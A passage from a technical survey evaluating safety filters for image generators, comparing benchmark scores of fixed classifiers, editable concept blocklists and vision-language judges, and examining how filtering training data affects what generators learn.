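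| Category | Unsafe share | Flagging everything | Q16 | MultiHeaded | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 65% | 0.786 | – | 0.757 | 0.847 |
| Political | 59% | 0.739 | 0.482 | 0.600 | 0.780 |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 0.686 | 0.571 | – | 0.780 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.681 | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.839 |
| Violence | 42% | 0.594 | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.738 |
| Spam | 40% | 0.568 | – | – | 0.537 |
| Health | 36% | 0.532 | 0.498 | – | 0.492 |
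| Deception | 35% | 0.516 | 0.652 | – | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.366 | 0.475 | – | 0.681 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.314 | 0.483 | – | 0.590 |
| Hate | 16% | 0.278 | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.423 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that filters handle sexual and shocking content best and need the most improvement on hate, harassment and self-harm. This looks much less certain when the filters are compared with one that blocks every picture (third column). On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.785, NudeNet 0.624 and LAION's NSFW detector 0.738, and blocking everything would have matched or beaten all of them. On hate, Q16 was mediocre but far from useless. It scored 0.533, nearly twice what blocking everything would score, and it missed 31% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of the others.

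### Categories missing from the list

Qu and colleagues read each filter's documentation and training data to decide which of the 11 categories it covered, and put dashes in place of scores for the rest. For the five conventional filters, they report overall scores for 18 of the 55 filter-category combinations. The largest benchmark in the field therefore doesn't show that filters fail on categories they weren't built for, because Qu and colleagues assumed this and didn't test it.

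*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) calls NudeNet and Q16 "limited by their fixed vocabularies" and replaces them with a vision-language judge. *InGuard* notes that a filter's target labels determine what it covers, so the filter may need to be adapted for gore or protected characters. Both claims are reasonable, but neither paper supports its claim with scores on categories the filters omit.

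The direct evidence comes from Rando and colleagues, who got violent images past the Stable Diffusion checker. They give examples but no counts. Leng and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They gave the image generator Bagel 30 unsafe phrases from five categories and filtered its output with an NSFW detector, which reduced the share of unsafe images from 47% to 27%. The remaining unsafe images probably include violence and hate that a detector of sexual content would miss, but the paper doesn't break them down by category.

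Q16 is a difficult case for the premise. It was trained on pictures labelled only as morally good or bad, yet it beats the score from flagging every image in six of the nine categories where Qu and colleagues tested it, including self-harm and hate. Its training pictures cover themes like harm and degradation, so these categories weren't entirely new to it. But fewer than 3,000 labelled pictures can't contain many examples of each kind of self-harm or hateful symbol. A vague label on top of CLIP evidently covers more than a list of body parts does, but it leaves unclear what the filter forbids, and an administrator can't use Q16 to block vapes and allow beer.

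Some concepts can't be detected from an image alone. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tests generators on pictures that look harmless but present false events as real. A picture of a flooded airport, for example, would be unacceptable because the airport never flooded. A classifier that sees only the pixels can't determine that, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

### Categories with too few labels

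A filter can also perform badly on a category it was trained to detect. MultiHeaded has an output for violence but scored only 0.426 on it, below the 0.594 that flagging every image would score. Its 800 training images covered five categories, so a shortage of labelled examples is a plausible cause.

Hate symbols show why the number and variety of examples matter. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V had classified as safe, including swastika tattoos and an antisemitic cartoon figure that circulates on forums. A swastika is a small geometric shape, and only its history makes it hateful. A classifier can't recognize it as hateful from general cues like blood or bare skin, so the symbol must have appeared in its training data, either in its own labels or in CLIP's captions. New symbols, which are new members of a known class in the terms of the last section, keep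 appearing, so an old training set covers a smaller share of them every year.

Qu and colleagues trained a small network on top of CLIP for each of the 11 categories, using 80% of their own pictures. On the remaining 20%, the networks reached an overall F1 of 0.859, far better than the ready-made filters had scored on the full benchmark. On outside datasets, they scored 0.954 for pornography, 0.801 for self-harm, 0.740 for violent behaviour and 0.365 for the pictures Q16 was trained on. As the paper describes them, the first three datasets contain only unsafe pictures, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The 0.365 is partly due to the Q16 dataset using a different definition, which counts a picture as unsafe if people rated it immoral.

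Labels clearly helped on pictures collected and judged the same way as the training set. But Qu and colleagues didn't vary the number of labeled pictures, so their results don't show that a shortage of labels causes the failures. Testing that would require training the same classifier on, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hateful pictures and comparing the results.

### From photographs to generated images

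In the toy example, the painted nude slipped through because the classifier had learned from photographs. The real filters show a similar pattern:

| Filter and category | Real-world pictures (F1) | Generated pictures (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker, sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW detector, sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet, sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16, violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
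| MultiHeaded, sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| MultiHeaded, violence | 0.247 | 0.533 |

In the sexual category, 69% of the real-world pictures were unsafe, compared with 61% of the generated ones. This difference again affects the comparison, because it lowers F1 on the generated pictures even for a filter that works equally well on both sets. But the effect is small. For a filter that catches 80% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, it would lower F1 by about 0.02, whereas the Stable Diffusion checker's F1 fell by 0.106. In the violence category, the difference in mix should raise F1 on the generated pictures, but Q16 still did worse on them.

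MultiHeaded is the most informative case because it was trained only on generated images and does worse on real-world ones. Generated images therefore aren't simply harder for filters. A filter does better on the kind of image it was trained on. This is roughly what the premise predicts, except that the effect depends on how images look as well as what they show.

Qu and colleagues then noticed two features in the generated pictures that the filters got wrong: artistic styles and grids of several small pictures. To test these features, they altered real photographs that the filters had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths, and also arranged each one into grids of 4, 9 and 16 tiles. After they discarded cases where the content had changed, 17 photographs and 153 variants remained. NudeNet, Q16 and the NSFW detector generally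 classified fewer variants correctly as the style became stronger or the grid became finer.

This is better evidence than the table because the subject stays the same and only the look changes, though there are just 17 photographs. The grid result also fits the earlier point that one embedding has to describe a whole picture. Qu and colleagues admit that it is an open question whether an unsafe subject remains unsafe in an artistic style, as in the paintings.

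### How good a narrow filter is at its own job

A defender of narrow filters can reply that none of this matters to an operator who only wants to block nudity, because a filter built for nudity should detect it accurately and doesn't need to recognise gore.

The best recent figures for testing this come from *KidsNanny* (2026), in which Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues ran newer filters on the 1,054 pictures in UnsafeBench's sexual category. They disclose that they work for the company that sells KidsNanny, so the figures for their own product deserve less trust than those for the others. The last row is again the imaginary filter that flags everything.

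| Filter | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | 59.0% | 40.7% | 91.2% | 7 ms |
| NudeNet | 68.0% | 78.2% | 74.0% | 35 ms |
| Adam-ViT | 69.0% | 67.8% | 81.2% | 7 ms |
| Freepik | 77.0% | 76.1% | 86.8% | 16 ms |
| KidsNanny, image stage only | 80.3% | 89.0% | 82.1% | 12 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 80.4% | 83.0% | 86.2% | 4,138 ms |
| Flagging everything | 64.8% | 100% | 64.8% | – |

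The first five are narrow filters of the kind this section describes, while LlavaGuard is a much larger vision-language model. Freepik's filter comes within four percentage points of LlavaGuard's accuracy and is over 250 times faster, which is a strong reason to use it in a service that handles millions of pictures a day. Nine in ten of the pictures FalconsAI flags are unsafe, but it misses more than half of all unsafe pictures.

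These pictures are also harder to classify than ordinary traffic, because the safe ones came up in searches for sexual terms and many are presumably borderline. On 11,685 pictures without people, all the filters correctly passed about 99%. A narrow filter can therefore be quite accurate when the forbidden pictures are blatant and the harmless ones contain no people, but it has more difficulty with pictures of clothed people.

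NudeNet is unreliable at detecting nudity in generated images. *TEA* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, ran it on pictures that FLUX.1-dev generated from prompts meant to elicit nudity. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them, while LlavaGuard rated only 11.5% as sexually explicit or nude. LlavaGuard surely misses some, but the paper also shows pictures from the model after erasure in which NudeNet flagged the shoulders and midriffs of clothed people. *VisualErase* (2026) likewise finds many false positives on skin-coloured or censored images. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a nudity detector was at best 73% accurate on images that the researchers had chosen because the nudity was easy to recognise.

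These studies show that a specialist filter can be unreliable even on nudity, the category with the most labels and the longest history. They didn't run the same test on photographs, so they don't show how much of the unreliability arises because the images are generated.

Researchers compensate by adjusting the confidence threshold for NudeNet detections, but they use different values. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) uses the default of 0.2, and *VisualErase* reports results at 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, explicitly to offset false positives. The papers also differ on what counts as nudity. *Haste Makes Waste?* includes bare buttocks, but the paper that uses 0.7 doesn't. A picture whose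 only detection is bare buttocks at a confidence of 0.5 would count as a failure of erasure in the first paper and a success in the second, so the success rates in these papers can't be compared directly.

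## Filters whose forbidden concepts can be changed at use

Some filters accept a new forbidden concept after training, as a word, a phrase or a page of written rules, so they aren't limited to the concepts their builders trained them on. They take the concept as an input, which the administrator supplies along with the prompt or picture, whereas an ordinary classifier has an output for each concept and must be retrained to add one.

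### A blacklist of embeddings

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) presents a prompt filter designed to be as easy to edit as a list of banned words. It keeps the list but compares embeddings instead of letters, because word lists miss paraphrases. A classifier trained on safe and unsafe prompts handles paraphrases better than a word list, but its owner has to retrain it to block something new, such as the name of a newly elected president.

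Unmodified CLIP embeddings are poor at detecting blacklisted concepts in a prompt because the other words interfere. In "a man gets murdered", three of the four words have nothing to do with murder. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trainable layer on top of the generator's text encoder, with 1.3 million weights to the encoder's 63 million. The layer uses cross-attention, the operation through which a prompt influences the image in a diffusion model. The queries come from the blacklisted concept, and the keys and values come from the prompt. For the concept "murder", most of the attention should go to "murdered", producing a summary of the prompt that is mainly about murder. The same prompt gets a different summary for "alcohol".

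The training data comes in pairs:

1. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, writes prompts that contain a given concept, such as "a man gets murdered".
2. It rewrites each one as a harmless twin, such as "a man gets kissed".
3. Training pulls the embedding of the concept towards that of the unsafe prompt, and pushes it away from the twin and from all the other prompts in the batch.

The usual form of this contrastive loss is

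$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_c,h_u)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h_c,h_u)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{\cos(h_c,h_n)/\tau}}$$

where $h_c$ is the embedding of the concept, $h_u$ that of the unsafe prompt, $h_n$ those of the prompts to push away, and $\tau$ a constant that sets how much small differences count. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the twin is the only prompt to push away. If the concept has a similarity of 0.8 to both prompts, the loss is 0.69. If training brings the twin down to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.13. The two prompts share everything except the murder, so the layer can tell them apart only by attending to that.

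The twins are essential. Liu and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing). On reworded prompts, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.607 when they trained without the twins. Replacing the cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered it only to 0.908.

The service stores one embedding per blacklisted concept, compares each with the incoming prompt, and blocks the prompt if any similarity exceeds a threshold. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond. The layer must be trained once for each text encoder, which takes half an hour on one graphics card. After that, adding a concept means computing one more embedding.

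### Results on held-out concepts

Liu and colleagues built a dataset called CoPro, with 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 safe and unsafe prompts. They trained on 578 of the concepts and held out the other 145. To test on the held-out concepts, they put them on the blacklist without changing the weights. "Explicit" prompts contain the concept's name. In "synonym" prompts, a language model has replaced the name, so a prompt for "physical abuse" mentions brutalization and bruised faces instead. Half of the test prompts are safe, so guessing would score 50%.

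| Method | Training concepts, explicit | Training concepts, synonym | Held-out concepts, explicit | Held-out concepts, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| Language model asked to classify the prompt | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

Latent Guard is as accurate on concepts it never saw as on those it trained on. As a statement about all filters, then, the premise is false. (Word matching still wins when the prompt names a held-out concept outright, and Liu and colleagues recommend running a word list first.)

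The equal scores slightly overstate how well the filter generalizes to held-out concepts. Word matching, which involves no training, also did much better on explicit prompts for held-out concepts than for training concepts, so the held-out test must be easier. This is probably because its blacklist is shorter, which gives safe prompts fewer chances to match something by accident. On explicit prompts, the filter's AUC is 0.985 for training concepts and 0.944 for held-out ones, so the share of pairs in which it ranks a safe prompt as more unsafe than an unsafe one rises from 1.5% to 5.6%. The AUC shows no gap for synonyms.

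The filter's AUC for explicit held-out prompts also rose with the number of training concepts, from 0.884 with 75 to 0.898 with 150 and 0.921 with 300. A finite training set still limits how well the filter matches concepts to prompts in general, but it doesn't rule out any particular concept.

A bigger reservation is that the 145 held-out concepts are mostly new members of familiar classes, because the same language model wrote the training and held-out lists from similar instructions, starting from examples of hate and violence. The test doesn't cover a new category, such as the museum's sacred object or the "stainless-steel" of Ni and colleagues. The safe prompts make it easier still. Mixtral had instructions to make them "very positive", so a filter could do quite well just by detecting a grim tone. Tone would be less useful for the museum, because its ordinary prompts aren't especially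 cheerful and a picture of a sacred object isn't grim.

On two public sets of prompts from outside CoPro, Latent Guard scored 79.4% and 70.1%, even with a threshold tuned separately for each set. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier on the same prompts with the same architecture, and it scored 73.7% and 65.4%. Latent Guard, the design with the editable list, was therefore about five points ahead on both sets in the cleanest comparison available between the two designs.

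Removing a concept from the list may work less well than adding one. When Liu and colleagues cut the blacklist of training concepts to a random tenth, accuracy on explicit prompts fell only from 86.8% to 81.0%. Half of the prompts were safe, so the filter must still have caught at least 62% of the unsafe ones. If the unsafe prompts were spread evenly over concepts, only about 10% of them concerned a concept still on the list, so the filter must have blocked more than half of the prompts about removed concepts.

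One possible cause is that the list contains many near-synonyms, so it still covers most of the same content after some concepts are removed. Another is that the layer has learned a general sense of "unsafe". Liu and colleagues found that safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters in its embeddings, although they never trained it to separate them. Either way, if a history teacher deletes "gun" from the school's list, the filter may still block pictures of muskets.

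### Comparing a picture with two texts

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, put the editable concept into an image filter instead. Stable Diffusion's checker uses only forbidden texts, but Espresso compares the picture with a forbidden text $c$ and an acceptable text $a$, and turns the two similarities into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{100\cos(x,c)}}{e^{100\cos(x,c)} + e^{100\cos(x,a)}}$$

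Here $x$ is the picture's embedding. Suppose a picture of the Star Wars robot R2D2 has a similarity of 0.27 to "R2D2" and 0.24 to "robot". Multiplying the difference of 0.03 by 100 gives 3, so $p$ is 0.95 and Espresso blocks the picture. A picture of some other robot might have similarities of 0.22 and 0.25, which makes $p$ 0.05.

Someone has to choose the acceptable text, which has the same role as the anchor concept in concept erasure. Das and colleagues used the general category for characters ("dog" for "Snoopy"), "man" or "woman" for celebrities, and an opposite for everything else. Finding suitable opposites took some trial and error. With "clothed" as the opposite of "nudity", the filter blocked acceptable pictures that showed a little bare skin, so they switched to "clean", which worked better.

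The formula accepts any pair of texts without training, but for their main results Das and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for each concept on ten forbidden and ten acceptable prompts with a picture for each, which took nine minutes. The fine-tuning isn't always crucial. A separate copy of CLIP estimated the probability that the delivered pictures showed the forbidden person. For Angelina Jolie, it was 0.12 without fine-tuning and 0.03 with it, and for Brad Pitt, 0.02 and 0.00. The filter and this evaluation both use CLIP, so they could make the same mistakes.

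Against MultiHeaded, the fixed classifier with five outputs, Espresso missed far fewer pictures:

| Forbidden concept | Acceptable text | Missed by MultiHeaded | Missed by Espresso | Wrongly blocked by MultiHeaded | Wrongly blocked by Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | clean | 39% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | peaceful | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Disturbing | pleasing | 89% | 53% | 1% | 1% |
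| Hateful | loving | 100% | 42% | 1% | 6% |

The forbidden pictures came from prompts likely to produce such content, but Das and colleagues don't describe checking that each picture contained it, so some of the misses may be harmless pictures. This affects both filters, and the gap between them is wide. Espresso still missed about half of the disturbing and hateful pictures. Das and colleagues attribute this to the words themselves, because "disturbing" covers many different things that a single text doesn't specify.

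Espresso can also perform badly when the forbidden text is only a name. Das and colleagues tested it on captions of everyday scenes, scoring how well the delivered pictures matched their prompts relative to unfiltered pictures, where 1 means no loss. With "Nemo" forbidden and "fish" as the acceptable text, the score was 0.37, so the filter must have replaced many innocent pictures. "Captain Marvel" scored equally low. When they changed the forbidden texts to "Nemo fish" and "Captain Marvel female superhero", the scores on a similar set of captions rose to 0.97 and 0.90.

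They attribute this to ambiguity, since Nemo is also the captain in a Jules Verne novel and two superheroes are called Captain Marvel. The formula may also contribute, because it forces a choice between two texts even when neither fits. A photograph of a kitchen might have a similarity of 0.14 to "Nemo" and 0.13 to "fish", both too low to indicate a match, which gives $p = 0.73$. Whatever the cause, an administrator who enters "Nemo" gets no warning that adding one word would keep most of the kitchen images from being flagged.

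Das and colleagues tested 11 concepts separately when they compared Espresso with fine-tuned generators. They say Espresso could take a list of concepts, but leave this for future work.

### Judges that read a written policy

Vision-language judges accept the most detailed instructions. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, and a language model processes these with the policy text and generates a verdict. The school's policy could read "Block smoking and vaping in any form, including devices that look like pens. Allow beer." A list of words or a pair of texts cannot express this policy. The administrator changes the policy by editing its text.

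*SafeVision (2025)* describes this kind of editing as a way to add harmful categories that were absent from training, with less need to retrain. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator (2026)* introduces a compact model that applies custom policies to images and text. It can return just a label when speed matters, or a short chain of reasoning that names the violated rule. Its training data includes examples of custom policies, which train it to follow rules as well as recognise harm.

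That practice matters because developers usually make these judges by fine-tuning a general vision-language model on labelled harmful images. If every training example follows the same policy, the model can get the right answers without using the policy. It may then flag wine even under a wine shop's policy, because wine was forbidden in training. Fine-tuning would have made an open-vocabulary model work like a fixed classifier, while running much more slowly than one.

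Ordinary accuracy can hide a judge's failure to adapt to a changed policy. Suppose a tester shows a judge 100 pictures of wine, once with a policy that forbids alcohol and once with a policy that allows it. A judge that always flags wine gets 50% of the answers right. If the tester counts only the pictures for which both answers are right, it gets 0%. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail (2026)* presents SafeEditBench, a benchmark for changing policies, and a judge, SafeGuard-VL. SafeGuard-VL is first trained on the meaning of unsafe content, without safe-or-unsafe labels, and later on policies. The paper reports that it performs better across policies than earlier fine-tuned judges and keeps its general reasoning ability. The same team made the benchmark and the judge, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. *PolicyShiftGuard (2026)* is another benchmark for the same problem.

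Some older evidence comes from models that nobody had fine-tuned as filters. In nine of UnsafeBench's 11 categories, including several that most conventional filters leave out, GPT-4V scored higher than it would have by flagging every picture. The categories came from OpenAI's content policy, though, so they may not have been new to an OpenAI model. BLIP-2 is a better case because Ni and colleagues used it on concepts like "frosted" and "arched". Its overall scores for each method were within about ten percentage points of the human raters'. This is only rough support, because overall scores can agree even when verdicts on single pictures differ.

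Judges are also slow. LlavaGuard takes about four seconds per picture. At that speed, checking a picture against 17 rules in separate calls, one after another, would take about 70 seconds. Putting all the rules in one policy avoids the extra calls, but the judge then has to apply them all without confusing one with another.

### What the underlying model has seen

CLIP and the vision-language models behind these filters were trained on captioned pictures. A concept that is new to the filter, such as "vape", can still appear many thousands of times in that data. The filter doesn't need to be trained on vapes if CLIP's training data already includes plenty of correctly captioned pictures of them.

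*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data (2024)* compares how often a concept appears in the training data with how well the model later classifies it without labelled examples. The relationship is roughly logarithmic:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of examples})$$

Accuracy therefore rises by the same amount each time the data increases tenfold. If $b$ were 8 percentage points, going from 100 pictures of a concept to 1,000 would add 8 points, and the next 8 would take another 9,000 pictures. Accuracy was significantly lower for concepts that didn't appear in the data at all.

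An editable filter is still limited by a finite set, its underlying model's training data, which is enormous but has few examples of some concepts. A sacred object that believers rarely photograph may have only a handful of captioned pictures on the web. If an administrator enters the object's name in the settings, the filter will accept it without a warning but match it poorly.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured where such gaps lie in *What Remains OOD?* (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data). They tested 37 CLIP-type models on their benchmark, OODConceptBench, which has 560 concept phrases in seven categories. For each model, they took 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, pets and common objects, found each picture's highest similarity to any phrase, and set a threshold that only 5% of the pictures exceeded. A model counted as recognising a concept if the picture's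 similarity to the right phrase was above this threshold. An embedding filter with a long list of concepts would work in much the same way.

The full set has 30,752 pictures. The hard set is the 14,285 of them that matched their own phrase worst, according to one early CLIP model. The last two columns compare models from 2021 and 2025 on the full set.

| Category | Full set, all models | Hard set, all models | Full set, 2021 models | Full set, 2025 models |
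|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lagged (affected by change over time) | 42.9% | 30.9% | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Fine-grained or texture | 57.4% | 24.6% | 56.4% | 59.5% |
| Environmental shift | 67.5% | 42.6% | 58.7% | 72.9% |
| Viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Cultural blind spots | 69.9% | 38.9% | 77.8% | 66.2% |
| Typographic conflict (text and picture disagree) | 79.0% | 53.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
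| Synthetic or fictional | 84.1% | 68.9% | 74.3% | 94.1% |

Fictional things, such as cartoon characters, are the easiest to block. Time-lagged concepts are the hardest on the full set, perhaps because few captions exist yet for new things. Administrators tend to add concepts when something new appears, so this weakness affects the cases where an editable list is most useful.

The decline in the cultural category probably isn't a trend, since all four models from 2025 belong to one family, SigLIP2. Its 2023 predecessor was even weaker in this category, while another 2023 model, trained on a different dataset, recognised 88.9% of the same pictures. Training data seems to matter more than the model's year.

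Results on the hard set also need caution, because Luo and colleagues collected many of the pictures through web search and relied on automatic filters to remove ordinary search errors. Mislabelled pictures match their labels badly, so they may have collected in the hard set. Still, even the best model recognised only 79.8% of the full set. These results are for embedding models. A vision-language judge can use written descriptions as well as names, but it still depends on its own image encoder, and its language model never receives details that the encoder loses.

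### Combinations and concepts without good words

A blacklist blocks a picture if any entry matches, which is the wrong rule for combinations like a child with an arcade machine, where each part is fine alone. The administrator could require both parts to match, but the filter would then fail whenever it missed either one. If it finds each part 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds both only 64% of the time. This rule would also block a picture of a child walking past the machine.

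When a filter is given a phrase such as "a child gambling", the phrase's embedding has to represent who is doing what. Luo and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which vision-language models failed at this kind of composition. A written policy can state the rule properly, but that isn't enough, because the detectors that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on some concept pairs did worse on the others.

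Some concepts are hard to put into words. A shop may want to block one particular floral pattern, but the description "blue flowers on white" would also match many others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing*, argue that text-based controls are inadequate for such concepts. They work with generators that accept a reference picture along with the prompt, so a user can request the pattern without describing it.

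In their method, whoever sets the rules supplies at least one example picture for each forbidden concept. The generator makes more pictures from the examples, and these train a small detector that checks the user's reference picture. If the detector finds the concept, the program computes a vector $v$ for the concept from the examples and removes it from the output $A$ of the cross-attention layers:

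$$A' = A - \frac{A \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

For $A = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. This removes the component of $A$ in the concept's direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

Using examples avoids the need for words, but each new concept now needs a trained detector, which is less convenient than editing a list. Training a detector can take little data. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP embeddings to tell pictures in their hard set from ordinary ones. The classifiers were 60% accurate with one example of each kind and 87% accurate with 30. They were separating whole categories from everyday pictures, and a single floral pattern could be easier or harder to detect. Still, the result suggests that CLIP's image embeddings often contain information that a concept's name fails to pick out.

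### The price of a long list

Every entry on a list is another chance to block a harmless picture by mistake. If each of $n$ concepts wrongly matches a share $p$ of harmless pictures, and the errors are independent, the list as a whole blocks

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Concepts on the list | Harmless pictures blocked at 0.1% per concept | Harmless pictures blocked at 1% per concept |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.7% | 15.7% |
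| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 723 | 51.5% | 99.9% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per concept, a list as long as that of Stable Diffusion's checker blocks few harmless pictures, but one as long as CoPro's blocks just over half of all harmless pictures. That rate is optimistic, since Espresso's false positive rates for single concepts ranged from 1% to 8% on 200 pictures. To keep the total false positive rate for 723 independent concepts at 1%, each concept could wrongly match only about one harmless picture in 72,000. Confirming a rate that low would take a very large set of test pictures.

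Real errors aren't independent, and this usually reduces the number of harmless pictures blocked. A beach photograph that wrongly matches "nude" will probably match "naked" and "topless" too, but the service can block it only once. Suppose each of the 723 concepts wrongly matches 0.1% of harmless pictures. If the concepts fall into about 72 groups of ten, and all the concepts in a group make the same mistakes, the list blocks 7% of harmless pictures. If all 723 make the same mistakes, it blocks only 0.1%. But if no two concepts ever match the same harmless picture, it blocks 72.3%, which is more than with independent errors. A list of unrelated things, such as vapes, one politician and a floral pattern, has less overlap than a list of slurs, so each entry blocks more additional harmless pictures.

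Luo and colleagues set the threshold using each harmless picture's highest similarity to any phrase on the list, so they don't have to guess how the errors are correlated. At most 5% of new harmless pictures should then match any of the 553 phrases they used. This guarantee holds only if the new pictures resemble those used to set the threshold, and the pictures a museum's filter would check are not much like the handwritten digits and pets that Luo and colleagues used.

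A longer list then makes the filter miss more pictures, because more entries push the threshold up. Luo and colleagues measured this rise while building the benchmark. Their threshold was 0.274 with 20 phrases, 0.302 with 60, and 0.303 with 200. Phrases beyond the first 60 or so barely raised it, presumably because they matched the same pictures as earlier ones. The measurements used pictures of handwritten digits and a slightly different rule, so the threshold might take more phrases to level off on real traffic.

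An operator can repeat the procedure for each customer's list, using a few thousand harmless pictures from that customer's traffic. If the service stores their embeddings, it only has to recompute the similarities and adjust the threshold when the list changes.

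## What happens when training images are filtered

When a developer filters a generator's training pictures, the filter's mistakes affect what the generator learns. The toy nudity classifier from earlier, for example, would remove nude photographs but leave painted nudes and gore, and the generator would learn both. This filtering would not help an administrator who later wants to forbid vapes, because every picture of a vape would still be in the data.

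### What the filter misses

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, measured such misses for one concept. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, so that a generator can't combine the two. The researchers tested more than 20 automatic detectors on about 10,000 captioned web pictures of people with human labels. The best one combined a vision-language model with a search of the caption for 556 words for children. It found 93.9% of the pictures with a child, but it also flagged 35.0% of those without one. (The search matches parts of words, so it finds "brat" in "celebration".)

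They then used this detector to filter two datasets. In the second, LAION-Face, it found only 87.3% of the pictures with a child. A pair of commercial services found 92.4%, but running them on the whole dataset would have cost about $23,400 and taken decades. The shares in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
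| Share showing a child, before | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| Share of all pictures the filter removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Share showing a child, after | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The pictures a filter misses matter if there are enough of them for a generator to learn from. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimate that three older versions of Stable Diffusion needed 200 to 600 pictures to imitate a person's face or an art style. If a dataset has 10,000 pictures of a politician and a filter catches 94% of them, the remaining 600 could be enough. Retraining with different numbers of pictures would have cost about $10 million for a single concept, so they used existing models to compare hundreds of people and styles, some rare and some common in the training data, and assumed that one face is about as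 easy to learn as another.

Creţu and colleagues also found that a removed concept can return. They concluded that filtering offers limited protection when a model's weights are private and none when they are public.

### Composition from the parts that remain

Even a filter that removes every image of a concept may not stop a model from generating it, because generators can combine things they learned separately. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the example of an avocado chair, which a model can draw after learning about avocados and chairs. It adds that combining them can fail if the text encoder doesn't keep the two concepts apart.

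Variety in the training data helps models handle new combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on some combinations from a grid and tested them on the rest. With the same number of training images, models that had seen many different combinations did better than models that had seen a few combinations many times. The study used a controlled task, but a web dataset presumably has plenty of variety too.

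This makes it hard for a developer to prevent a forbidden combination, such as the child with an arcade machine. Removing every picture that shows both still leaves pictures of children in other settings and of arcade machines with other players. The developer would do better to remove one of the parts entirely, which is why Creţu and colleagues filtered out children in general. They also cite a more drastic case, in which the developers of GLIDE, an early OpenAI generator, removed all people from one training set and afterwards couldn't get the model to draw any. That filtering seems to have worked, but few customers want a generator that can't draw people.

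### No Safe Dose

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how much the unsafe share of the training data matters when everything else stays the same. They trained the same flow-matching model, with 1.2 billion weights, separately on seven versions of a dataset. LlavaGuard, the vision-language judge from earlier sections, had labelled 96,000 of the dataset's 7.94 million pictures (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed all of these from one version and added copies of them to others to raise the unsafe share. The pictures came from other generators, including FLUX and Midjourney.

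Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts aimed at nine kinds of unsafe content. LlavaGuard classified all the images, and three other classifiers (LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma-2 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker) served as a check on the pattern of results.

| Training pictures | Unsafe pictures among them | Unsafe share | Outputs LlavaGuard judged unsafe |
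|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Increasing the share of unsafe images in the training data led to more unsafe outputs, with little further increase above a 5% share. All four classifiers ranked the models trained with 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe images in the same order. The increase appeared only for prompts aimed at unsafe content. On harmless prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of every model's outputs were unsafe.

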